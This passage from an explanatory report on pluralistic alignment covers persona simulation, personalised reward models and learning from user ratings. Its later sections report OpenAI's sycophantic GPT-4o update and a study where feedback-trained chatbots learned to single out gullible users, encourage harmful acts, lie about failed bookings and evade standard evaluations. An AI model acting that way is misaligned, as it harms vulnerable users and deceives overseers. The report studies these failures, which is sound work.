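For conversations that were not in the training data, demographic traits raised the score by 0.060, and a few of the user's own judgments with no traits raised it by 0.094. When the training data included other people's judgments of the same conversations, traits added only 0.013. *Beyond Demographics*, which also used DICES, found almost no benefit from traits for new raters, possibly because its training data included other people's ratings of the same texts.

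Adding traits did not help on every task. On unfamiliar texts, it slightly lowered the scores for detecting irony, from 0.555 to 0.542, and abusive language about Brexit, from 0.567 to 0.558. Without a comparison to shuffled groups like the one in the 2023 study, it is also hard to know how much of the gain on DICES came from the demographic information itself.

### Asking a language model to play a group member

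A developer who has no data from a group can describe one of its members in a prompt and ask a language model to answer as that person would. Researchers call this persona prompting and call a collection of simulated people a silicon sample. The method matters for alignment because some developers now use simulated people in place of human raters.

A simulated population can be accurate about the whole population, each group or each person, and accuracy at one level doesn't guarantee accuracy at another. Suppose a developer simulates the two groups that split 60–40 and 40–60.

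| How the simulated people answer | Share choosing A overall | Share choosing A in each group | Correct about a given person | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives their group's majority answer | 50% (correct) | 100% and 0% (wrong) | 60% | 100% |
| Each person answers at random, at their group's rate | 50% (correct) | 60% and 40% (correct) | 52% | 4% |

The first method predicts individuals as well as group membership allows, but it removes all disagreement within the groups. The second reproduces both groups perfectly but predicts any one person barely better than a coin toss would.

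There is good evidence that personas can help language models match a population's survey answers. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested six language models on 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys. They gave each simulated person five attributes of a real respondent. The distribution of answers was closer to the real one than when the models received no persona, and the improvement was greatest on questions that divided people. Choosing the attributes most strongly correlated with the answers in real survey data worked better than letting a language model choose them.

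The choice of attributes also mattered in a test reported in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026). Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance from real answer distributions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.199 on one benchmark but by only 0.023 on another. Adding education as well made almost no difference.

The same simulations often fail for individuals. Chen and colleagues asked four models, ranging from a small one to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer as real survey respondents. When the models gave a probability for each option, their overall distributions came close to those in the American survey. But no model predicted individual answers better than a lookup table of the usual answers from people with the same demographics. The table was right 59% of the time on the American survey. On the World Values Survey, it was right about 39% of the time, compared with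 28% for the best model.

In Wang's European study, simulated people given only an age and gender produced country averages that had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Within countries, the typical correlation between a simulated person's answer and the real person's was at most 0.03 in the main tests. On a set of 22 questions, describing the two ends of the answer scale in words raised it from 0.01 to 0.08, still far below the 0.21 that a few demographic facts can achieve. The models reproduced some of the differences between countries but almost none of the differences between people in the same country. They were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results estimated the country averages more accurately than the models did.

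### How personas flatten groups

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine language models with American opinion polls. They prompted the models to answer as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. Most models moved somewhat closer to each group's opinions, but they still matched some groups much better than others. Even without a persona, one OpenAI model typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer. Its answers matched the most common opinion among liberals but did not represent liberals who disagreed.

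In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected free-text answers from 3,200 people and four models from 2023. The models adopted personas covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. On nearly every measure, their answers were less varied than those of people with that identity. Making GPT-4's word choice more random didn't restore the human range of opinion, even at a level where the text stopped making sense.

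The researchers also asked some participants to write as members of a group they didn't belong to. For several identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what group members wrote about themselves. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. The researchers think the models' answers resemble the imitations because text on the internet rarely identifies its author's demographic group, and text that names a group is often written by outsiders.

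Newer models still exaggerate how much a group determines its members' opinions. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained 60–69% of the variation in gender-role attitudes among simulated people, compared with about 10% among real people. For confidence in banks, the figure was as much as 67% among simulated people, compared with 1.5% among real people. Larger models did no better. A company that used the simulations to find the group most enthusiastic about something would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

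In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse problem, that different personas become too similar. As they added details such as education and decision-making style, the model's internal representations of the personas moved closer together. Real groups that disagreed strongly also did not reliably disagree when simulated. For ratings of how appealing websites looked, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was −0.37 for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible, because a model can exaggerate differences on political questions, where stereotypes are plentiful, and misplace them on matters of taste, where it has little information.

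Some flattening comes from prediction itself, because a method that always gives the most likely answer for a type of person produces less variety than real people do, as the first row of the simulation table shows. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found that conventional statistical models as well as language models produced too little variety when predicting political attitudes in Taiwan. Asking for a full distribution avoids this problem for a single question, but a developer could match every question's distribution and still simulate people whose combinations of answers are unrealistic. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), simulated people reproduced the range of real respondents' full sets of answers less well than a method that drew the answer to each question independently.

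Developers also cannot assume that personas work best where human data is scarce. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that persona prompting was the least consistent, and often the least accurate, of the prompting methods it compared. The method did particularly badly for some of the groups it was supposed to represent, such as people over 50.

### Where group data is worth having

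Demographic records are still useful because many decisions concern groups, not individuals. Suppose an update reduces satisfaction from 80% to 40% in a demographic group that makes up 5% of users and raises it from 80% to 83% among everyone else. Overall satisfaction rises to almost 81%, so a developer who checks only the average will approve the update. Checking each group would reveal that the minority's satisfaction has halved, without requiring the developer to guess what any particular person wants.

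Rankings of language models vary between demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Age therefore deserves attention in an evaluation, although models with nearly equal scores can change places because of small differences in preference or by chance.

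Group data can also show who is missing from the feedback. All nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested were poor matches for the opinions of people aged 65 and over, and OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT included almost nobody of that age. A developer who notices such a gap can recruit more older raters or, if the pool already includes some, give their answers more weight.

When a developer knows nothing else about a user, a group rate is a reasonable first guess. *PERSEVAL*'s results on unfamiliar conversations support using traits this way, as does the 60–40 example, where using traits raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. The guess becomes harmful if the developer treats it as knowledge and doesn't revise it once the user has made some choices.

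### Judging a person by accurate group statistics

Suppose an assistant learns that a user is 70 and gives her simpler answers because 60% of users her age prefer them. The statistic is accurate, but she is one of the other 40%. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in her position has a moral complaint beyond having received worse answers.

Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends generalisation as an unavoidable part of reasoning. Even evidence that seems personal depends on it. A user's complaint about an earlier answer, for example, is relevant only because people who complain about something usually continue to dislike it. On this view, an inference from age is faulty if the statistic is weak or the assistant ignores better evidence, but not just because it is statistical. Similarly, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *We Are All Different* (2011) argues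 that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available about them, which can include facts about their group.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that group statistics differ importantly from evidence about an individual case. If an unidentified taxi injures someone and one company owns most of the town's taxis, the taxi probably belonged to that company. Yet many people think a court should not hold the company liable on that basis alone. In Thomson's view, this is because the company's share of taxis lacks the causal connection to the accident that a witness's report would have. By the same reasoning, the user's own complaint is evidence about her because her preference caused it, whereas the age statistic would be almost the same whatever she preferred. One reply is that choosing how to phrase an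 answer is much less serious than imposing liability and may not need such strong evidence.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson bases the complaint on autonomy. People shape their own lives partly through their choices, so respecting them as individuals means giving proper weight to those choices and not assuming that their group determines what they will do. On this view, an assistant may consider a user's age but may not let it override what she has asked for.

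Rima Basu goes further in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019), arguing that a belief about someone can itself wrong them, even if the evidence supports it. Philosophers often discuss the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Many people think she wronged him even if most of the Black men in the building did work there. People who think evidence alone should determine belief can agree, but they would say the wrong was in how she treated him, or in the history that made her mistake insulting.

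Wang and colleagues object that using a model to simulate members of a marginalised group means speaking for people who could speak for themselves. They compare this with caregivers who advocated medical treatment for autism when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. They also warn that prompting a model with a demographic identity encourages people to regard group differences as fixed. They found that when the aim was only to collect varied ideas, personas based on random personal details, such as a favourite meal, generally produced at least as much variety as personas based on race or gender. They accept that simulations may be justified for pilot studies or when the material would distress human participants.

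The strength of the complaint depends on what the system does with its guess. Giving a simpler answer does little harm if the user can see and change it. Leaving out the Pell Grant because a student's postcode suggests a wealthy family is much worse, since the student may never learn what was missing. These errors also affect the same people repeatedly. Someone who differs from their age group on ten settings will get ten unsuitable defaults, however accurate each group statistic is.

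Generalising from a demographic group to its members is easiest to defend when learning about each individual is expensive, as it often is for insurers and courts. But an AI assistant can usually just ask the user how much detail she wants.

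## Estimating one person's preferences from population data and a few answers

When an assistant asks a user how much detail she wants, it gets one answer about one topic, and most people will tolerate only a few such questions. Estimates of a person's preferences based on so few answers are noisy. Developers can make them more reliable through partial pooling, which takes the population's preferences as a first guess and revises that guess using the person's own answers.

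### A first guess that answers revise

Suppose that people choose between brisk and gentle answers to many prompts, and that the population picks the brisk one 60% of the time. A new user makes five such choices and picks the brisk answer once. Her record alone suggests a rate of 20%, but five choices are few. Partial pooling counts the population's rate as if it were a number of earlier answers from her:

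estimate = (n₀ × m + k) / (n₀ + n)

Here m is the population's rate, n is the number of choices she has made, and k is the number of those choices that were brisk. The population's rate counts for as much as n₀ choices, where n₀ depends on how much people differ.

Take two populations that both average 60%. In the uniform population, most people have rates between 45% and 75%. In the polarised population, more than four in ten people pick the same kind of answer at least nine times out of ten. If individual rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, the average is worth ten answers in the uniform population and one in the polarised population. The same five choices then give

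uniform: (10 × 0.6 + 1) / (10 + 5) = 47%

polarised: (1 × 0.6 + 1) / (1 + 5) = 27%

Hardly anyone in the uniform population has a rate near 20%, so her four gentle picks were probably partly luck. In the polarised population, about one person in eight almost always picks the gentle answer, and she may well be one of them. The spread of preferences matters as much as the average. If she had picked the brisk answer twice, her estimated rate would be 53% in the uniform population and 43% in the polarised one, so the developer would give her a brisk answer in the first and a gentle answer in the second.

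Asking each person the same question more than once can reveal n₀, which one anonymous pick per person cannot. People would contradict themselves about 44% of the time in the uniform population and 24% in the polarised one.

The first guess can also come from a demographic group. Suppose 70% of people her age pick brisk answers, and n₀ is unchanged in each population. After her five choices, the estimate is 28% in the polarised population, where her age now barely matters, and 53% in the uniform population, where her age still determines which answer she gets.

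Partial pooling keeps the average error across users low, but its estimates are less accurate for unusual users. If someone in the uniform population picks the brisk answer one time in ten, their estimate would typically be 43% after five choices, 27% after 20 and 18% after 50. If the developer is right about the spread, fewer than one person in 10,000 is that unusual. But if the developer measured the spread among raters, and users differ more than raters do, the estimates will be slow to adjust for many more people.

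People's preferences also change, but the formula gives a choice from last year the same weight as one from today. Suppose a user in the polarised population picked the brisk answer 20 times in a row while she had a job, then lost the job and picked it in only one of her next five choices. The estimate would be 83%. Counting each old answer as a tenth of a new one lowers it to 45%. Discounting old answers makes the estimate noisier for people whose tastes have stayed the same, so the right rate depends on how quickly people change, and a developer can learn that only by following the same people over time.

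### How many answers to ask for

The table shows how often a developer could predict a user's next choice in these two populations by always guessing the likelier pick.

| What the developer has | Uniform population | Polarised population |
|---|---|---|
| The population's rate only | 60% | 60% |
| One answer from the user | 60% | 76% |
| Five answers from the user | 61% | 80% |
| The user's exact rate | 65% | 83% |

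The last row shows the best achievable result, which is limited by people's inconsistency. In the polarised population, one answer from her brings most of the possible gain. In the uniform population, one answer from her doesn't change the prediction, because the brisk answer remains the better guess whichever she picks. Even perfect information about her would add only five points.

A developer who can learn most of what they need about a user's preferences from five answers has little reason to keep five hundred, which matters for privacy. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a method for adapting reward models to new users, suggests anonymising personal data, storing as little of it as possible and limiting how long developers keep it.

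But the table covers only one kind of choice. People also differ over formality, humour, caution and much else, and few people would want to answer five questions about each.

### Learning about one preference from another

Population data can also show which preferences go together. From Netflix ratings, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.57 between people's tastes for the two *Kill Bill* films and −0.41 between their tastes for *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. So one rating from a new viewer gives some evidence about films they haven't rated.

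Low-rank reward models apply the same idea to text. Each user's reward is again a sum of feature scores φ with personal weights w, but the model learns a small number of shared features, called factors, from many users' choices:

r(user, response) = w₁φ₁(response) + w₂φ₂(response) + …

Suppose the factors are practicality and warmth. The brisk answer to the career prompt scores 2 on practicality and 0 on warmth, and the gentle one scores 1 and 2, so the brisk answer is 1 point ahead on practicality and 2 behind on warmth. For a user who weights practicality at 1 and warmth at 0.2, its overall lead is 1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she picks it 65% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.5 and 1, the lead is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, and the predicted rate is 18%. The developer can estimate a user's weights from choices on any prompts and apply them to responses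 that nobody has rated.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fit the factors and weights together, using comparisons labeled by who made them. For a new user, they keep the factors fixed and choose the weights that make the user's few picks most probable. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes nearly the same structure, with many shared parameters and a short vector for each person. The learned factors have no names such as "warmth". An individual weight also has no fixed meaning, because a developer can mix the factors together and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction.

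*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) reduces the number of answers needed from each user by choosing the questions. After each answer, its method, PReF, works out which weights are still plausible and looks for a pair of responses for which the predicted preference varies most across those weights. In tests, mostly on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. PReF is meant to need 10 to 20 answers per user.

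These methods differ in what they assume about a user who has given few answers. PReF pulls the user's weights towards zero, which represents no preference. *LoRe* requires non-negative weights that sum to one, so it models each user as a blend of the factors. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to partial pooling. It splits each user's weights into the population's weights and a personal departure, and penalises large departures, so the estimate for a user with few answers stays near the population's.

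Such a model may be unable to represent unusual users. With one factor, *LoRe* cannot represent somebody who dislikes what the factor rewards. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation of users with opposing tastes, one-factor *LoRe* predicted 51% of choices correctly, while their own model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. *LoRe* caught up once it had two factors. No set of weights can capture a preference that none of the factors measures. If nobody in the training data used a screen reader, for example, there may be no factor for how well an answer reads aloud, and a blind user's choices will look random.

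### Inferring a profile from the answers

An earlier design replaces the weighted sum with something more flexible. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a hidden profile z, a list of numbers that the reward model receives along with the response. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z. Another scores responses given z. Training maximises

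average of log P(picks | z) − KL( q(z | answers), p(z) )

The term on the left measures how well profiles drawn from the encoder's distribution q predict the user's picks. The term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, a fixed distribution that represents the population. A user's profile therefore moves away from the population's only as far as better predictions justify, which is another form of partial pooling.

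To estimate a new user's preferences, the developer runs a few of the user's answers through the encoder, without further fitting. The training data must include several comparisons from each person, but it doesn't need demographic details. If q is still wide after a few answers, the estimate is uncertain, and the developer can ask a question that would narrow q.

The encoder can only recognise patterns of answers like those in its training data, so it may give an unusual user a familiar profile and then fail to correct it. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, variational preference learning scored 78% after five answers and 80% after 10 and 20, while PReF rose from 77% to 85%. Bose and colleagues also found that variational preference learning gained little from extra answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*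 (2026) combines the two designs by using an encoder to estimate a distribution over a new user's factor weights.

A developer can also skip the training and put a user's earlier judgments in a language model's prompt. Lo and colleagues tested one version in which a search model selects the five past judgments most relevant to the new text. This requires only a handful of answers per user and no dataset of linked comparisons. However, the first guess about the user comes from what the language model learned in training, and the developer cannot set or inspect n₀.

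Without that control, a model can read far too much into one observation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list lasting facts about people from their conversations with chatbots, and had annotators check whether the conversations supported them. Of 1,225 facts that annotators doubted, 54% were over-generalisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as concluding that someone who asked for a fictional cover letter had five years of marketing experience.

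The problem was worse with real conversations than with the simulated ones used in most earlier tests, but it can be partly fixed. In a small trial with 250 of these facts, a classifier trained on the annotators' judgments flagged unsupported claims, and the original model revised them. The share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### Why it helps if other users differ

Although disagreement between users makes a single reward model less accurate, it can make a factored reward model more accurate. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks what a developer needs from the other users to learn each user's best response efficiently.

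Suppose that every user gives practicality and warmth equal weight, (1, 1), and that the developer's factors put a response's practicality 1 too high and its warmth 1 too low. The two errors cancel in every user's total, so they do no harm to predictions for these users, and no amount of data from them can expose the errors. But for a new user who likes practicality and dislikes warmth, with weights of (1, −1), the response's score is off by 2. If the training data had included such people, their choices would have revealed the problem.

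In general, let g be the error in the factor scores and w a user's weights. The average squared effect of the error on users' rewards is

average of (w·g)² = gᵀGg, where G = average of wwᵀ

When people who like warmth are balanced by people who dislike it just as much, a single reward model learns a warmth preference of zero. A factored model can still learn to measure warmth from both groups, because their opposing preferences don't cancel when squared.

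Kang's condition requires gᵀGg to stay above some positive level for every error that could change the model's top-ranked response for some user while barely changing the weights. The condition holds if users' weights vary in every direction, which makes G invertible.

When this condition holds, always acting on the current best fit keeps the developer's total loss bounded, however long the system runs. The loss is the gap in reward between a user's best response and the response the model ranks first. Kang's theorem shows that when the condition fails, the worst-case total loss of any method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

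The theorem has two other important assumptions: a bounded family of possible models, and a clear gap between each user's best response and the runner-up. The result may depend mostly on these two. Kang's guarantee for data that a developer has already collected uses only them and not the diversity condition. Under them, two models that predict nearly identical choices should also rank the same response first, so they seem to mostly rule out the failure that the diversity condition is meant to exclude.

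The theorem also assumes a fixed set of users, so it does not cover newcomers. In the main simulation, ten users supplied 40,000 comparisons each. The result is most useful as a reason to recruit raters with varied combinations of preferences, since a rater whose tastes resemble everyone else's adds little information about the factors.

### Tests on people outside the training data

Kang calls the evidence for personalisation mixed, citing 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which methods without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones or better. The most striking positive result came from *LoRe*. Bose and colleagues took 1,286 participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, trained on half of them, and adapted to the rest with about four examples per person. *LoRe* predicted the new people's choices 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a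 single reward model.

That ten-point gain was probably not real. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, the same as an off-the-shelf reward model. Bose and his co-authors confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

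Eldagla and her...

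## Learning from the reactions of a product's users

Most of the feedback described so far came from people recruited to give it. Once a product is in use, its developer also receives signals from users, such as a thumbs up or down on a response, a choice between two versions, or a return visit the next day. These users wrote their prompts to meet real needs, so nobody has to guess what they wanted. But very few users press the feedback buttons, and even a signal that covers every user can improve on average while many of them end up worse off.

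### Who presses the button

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google software developers who used an internal coding assistant. Every response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers used them on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

With so few ratings, a small group that rates often can determine the result. Suppose a chatbot with 100,000 users gets a warmer tone, and 5% of those users treat it as a companion.

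| | Users | Approve of the change | Press a button | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 5,000 | 90% | 10% | 450 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 190 | 285 |
| Total | 100,000 | 42.5% | about 1% | 640 | 335 |

About two thirds of the ratings are thumbs up, although most users dislike the change. The companion users supply 51% of the ratings.

If the developer knows which ratings came from companion users, and knows from its logs that they make up 5% of all users, it can reweight the ratings. It takes the approval rate among each group's raters and weights it by the group's share of the population:

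0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 40% = 42.5%

Survey researchers call this poststratification. It gives the right answer here because, within each group, the people who press a button approve as often as those who don't. If people who approve were instead twice as likely to press a button as people in the same group who disapprove, the recorded rates would be 95% and 57%, and the reweighted estimate would be 59%, still on the wrong side of one half. Kallus (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?* that reweighting is enough only if the recorded traits explain who is missing from the data.

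Without that assumption, true approval could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.7%, because the developer knows only that 640 users approve and 335 don't, and the other 99,025 could hold either view. The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't answer. A short survey sent to 1,000 randomly chosen users and answered by 600 of them would narrow the range to 40 percentage points.

Even a perfect correction improves only the estimate for the population or a group. Reweighting makes each rating from outside the companion group stand for 200 users, but the developer learns nothing more about any one of them.

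### Reactions that need no button

Users can also show their reactions in their next message. Nam and her co-authors had a language model label the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons recorded. When two people checked a sample, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time.

This signal has its own response bias. About 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, perhaps because users have to complain to get a bad answer fixed but gain nothing by praising a good one. The method also cannot score the third of conversations that contained only one message, whether the user left satisfied or gave up. The study included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it left out anyone who tried the assistant briefly and abandoned it.

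Continued use has no such gap, since every user either returns or doesn't, but it is hard to interpret. In the Google data, the correlation between the tone of someone's messages in one month and whether they returned in the next was only 0.15. People return to a product because it helps them, because their employer expects it, or because they find it hard to stop. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, frequent use doesn't prove that a product benefits its users.

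Departures can also make ratings look better. If 60 of 100 users approve of a product and 20 of the other 40 leave, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer can avoid this by counting everyone who was there at the start.

### An average gain that hides losses

Companies usually evaluate an update with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version. Random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from chance, so the difference in their approval rates measures the update's average effect. But each person sees only one version, so nobody observes how they would have reacted to the other.

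Suppose 50% of one group approve of the old version and 55% of the other group approve of the new one. Write x for the share of users who would approve only of the old version. These are the people who lose from the update. Three facts limit x:

- Everyone in x approves of the old version, so x is at most 50%.
- Everyone in x disapproves of the new version, so x is at most 100% − 55% = 45%.
- The share who would approve only of the new version must be 5 points larger than x, because approval rose by 5 points. This allows x to be zero.

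The share who lose is therefore between 0 and 45%, and both extremes fit the test equally well.

| | Fewest possible losers | Most possible losers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of both versions | 50% | 5% |
| Approve only of the old version | 0% | 45% |
| Approve only of the new version | 5% | 50% |
| Approve of neither | 45% | 0% |

In general, if a is the approval rate of the old version and b that of the new one,

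max(0, a − b) ≤ x ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

The same arithmetic limited how many people could hold two preferences at once. Kallus proves that no method can narrow the range using the two rates alone, however many users take part in the test.

Separate results for subgroups can narrow it. Suppose half the users are new and half are long-standing.

| | Approve of the old version | Approve of the new version | Would approve only of the old version |
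|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 30% | 65% | 0% to 30% |
| Long-standing users | 70% | 45% | 25% to 55% |
| All users | 50% | 55% | 12.5% to 42.5% |

Approval among long-standing users fell by 25 points, so the update must have made things worse for at least a quarter of them. The developer now knows that it made things worse for at least one in eight of all users, which the overall rates could not show.

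Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Based on the overall rates alone, the change might have harmed nobody. Once Kallus added what the researchers had recorded about each person beforehand, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero, so some people must have been better off with private counselling, though the data were not enough to identify them.

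Even giving each group its preferred version could leave some users with the wrong one. If the developer in the example gave new users the new version and kept the old one for everybody else, average approval would rise to 67.5%. The share of users who dislike their version but would have approved of the other could still be anywhere from zero to 30%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of user signals misleading a developer. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The model soon proved sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation,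 and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

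Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

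Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful, and tested those on users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and more of them came back each day. Choosing a version this way pushes a product towards whatever the test measures, even without any training on the ratings. OpenAI later admitted that GG, the version it restored, was also too sycophantic.

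We can't tell from the episode how many users were worse off. The testers liked HH on average, but OpenAI's accounts don't include the approval rates needed to calculate the bounds. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who are as self-selected as the people who press thumbs-up buttons. Testers and critics could also have reacted differently without wanting different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests that the same person might enjoy flattery today but tire of it by next week.

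The most serious harm may involve groups too small for an A/B test to detect. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. In a test with 100,000 users on each version, a group making up 0.07% of users would have 70 members per version. If all 70 users given an update turned against it, approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the difference in approval between the two versions by about 0.2 points.

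OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its evaluations, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, offer users more control, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its first account noted that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users. But commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In June 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* reported a subpoena for documents on matters including user engagement and retention, and Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* reported that it also covers sycophancy.

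### Training that singles out a few users

GPT-4o's flattery was general enough for people to notice within days. An earlier experiment had shown that training on user feedback could produce a much less noticeable problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, which already had safety training, on the reactions of simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers then treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the model on both.

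In one setting, simulated users described problems such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on it. The other users' profiles described them as independent, and the rating model did not simulate them as gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately. In one example, it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets.

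The model could identify gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by colour. In another, users' opening messages gave no clue to their type, so the model had to work it out during the conversation. There, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with everyone else.

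Average scores hide this kind of behaviour. If a model acts harmfully with only 2% of users, most of its conversations are fine, and standard test prompts may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Ratings go up because the harmed users approve, so an A/B test would count them among the users who gained.

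The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some settings. In one setting, the chatbot had learned to lie to users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking at all.

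The experiment shows that such targeting can arise but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers designed the gameable users to reward bad behaviour, and language models played all of the users. The models are also old and small by current standards, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o episode has since confirmed that ratings from real users can favour sycophancy, but OpenAI described a general shift, not one aimed at particular people. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Memory could also supply the cues a model needs to target particular users.

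### Looking for opposite effects

The most direct way to find out who loses from an update is to show the same users both versions at different times, in random order, and count the people who approve only of the old one. Showing each version once isn't enough, because even if everyone's reactions were pure chance, with a 50% probability of approving of the old version and 55% for the new one, 22.5% of people would approve only of the old version. As with repeated comparisons by raters, showing each version twice separates chance from lasting preference. Under pure chance, only about 5% of people would approve of the old version both times and the new one neither time, compared with 22.5% if the people who approved only of the old version had firm preferences.

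The first version people use can affect how they react to the second. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend, a reaction they could hardly have had without using the warmer model first. Randomizing the order of the versions balances such effects across the population but not for each person. Short trials also miss harms that take months to appear.

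Breaking results down by topic or product setting requires no extra exposure. In a passage Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these topics as exceptions among those it examined. A breakdown can also help trace a fault to its source. Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem* reports that, after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins far too often, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The training for that personality had rewarded playful comparisons with creatures.

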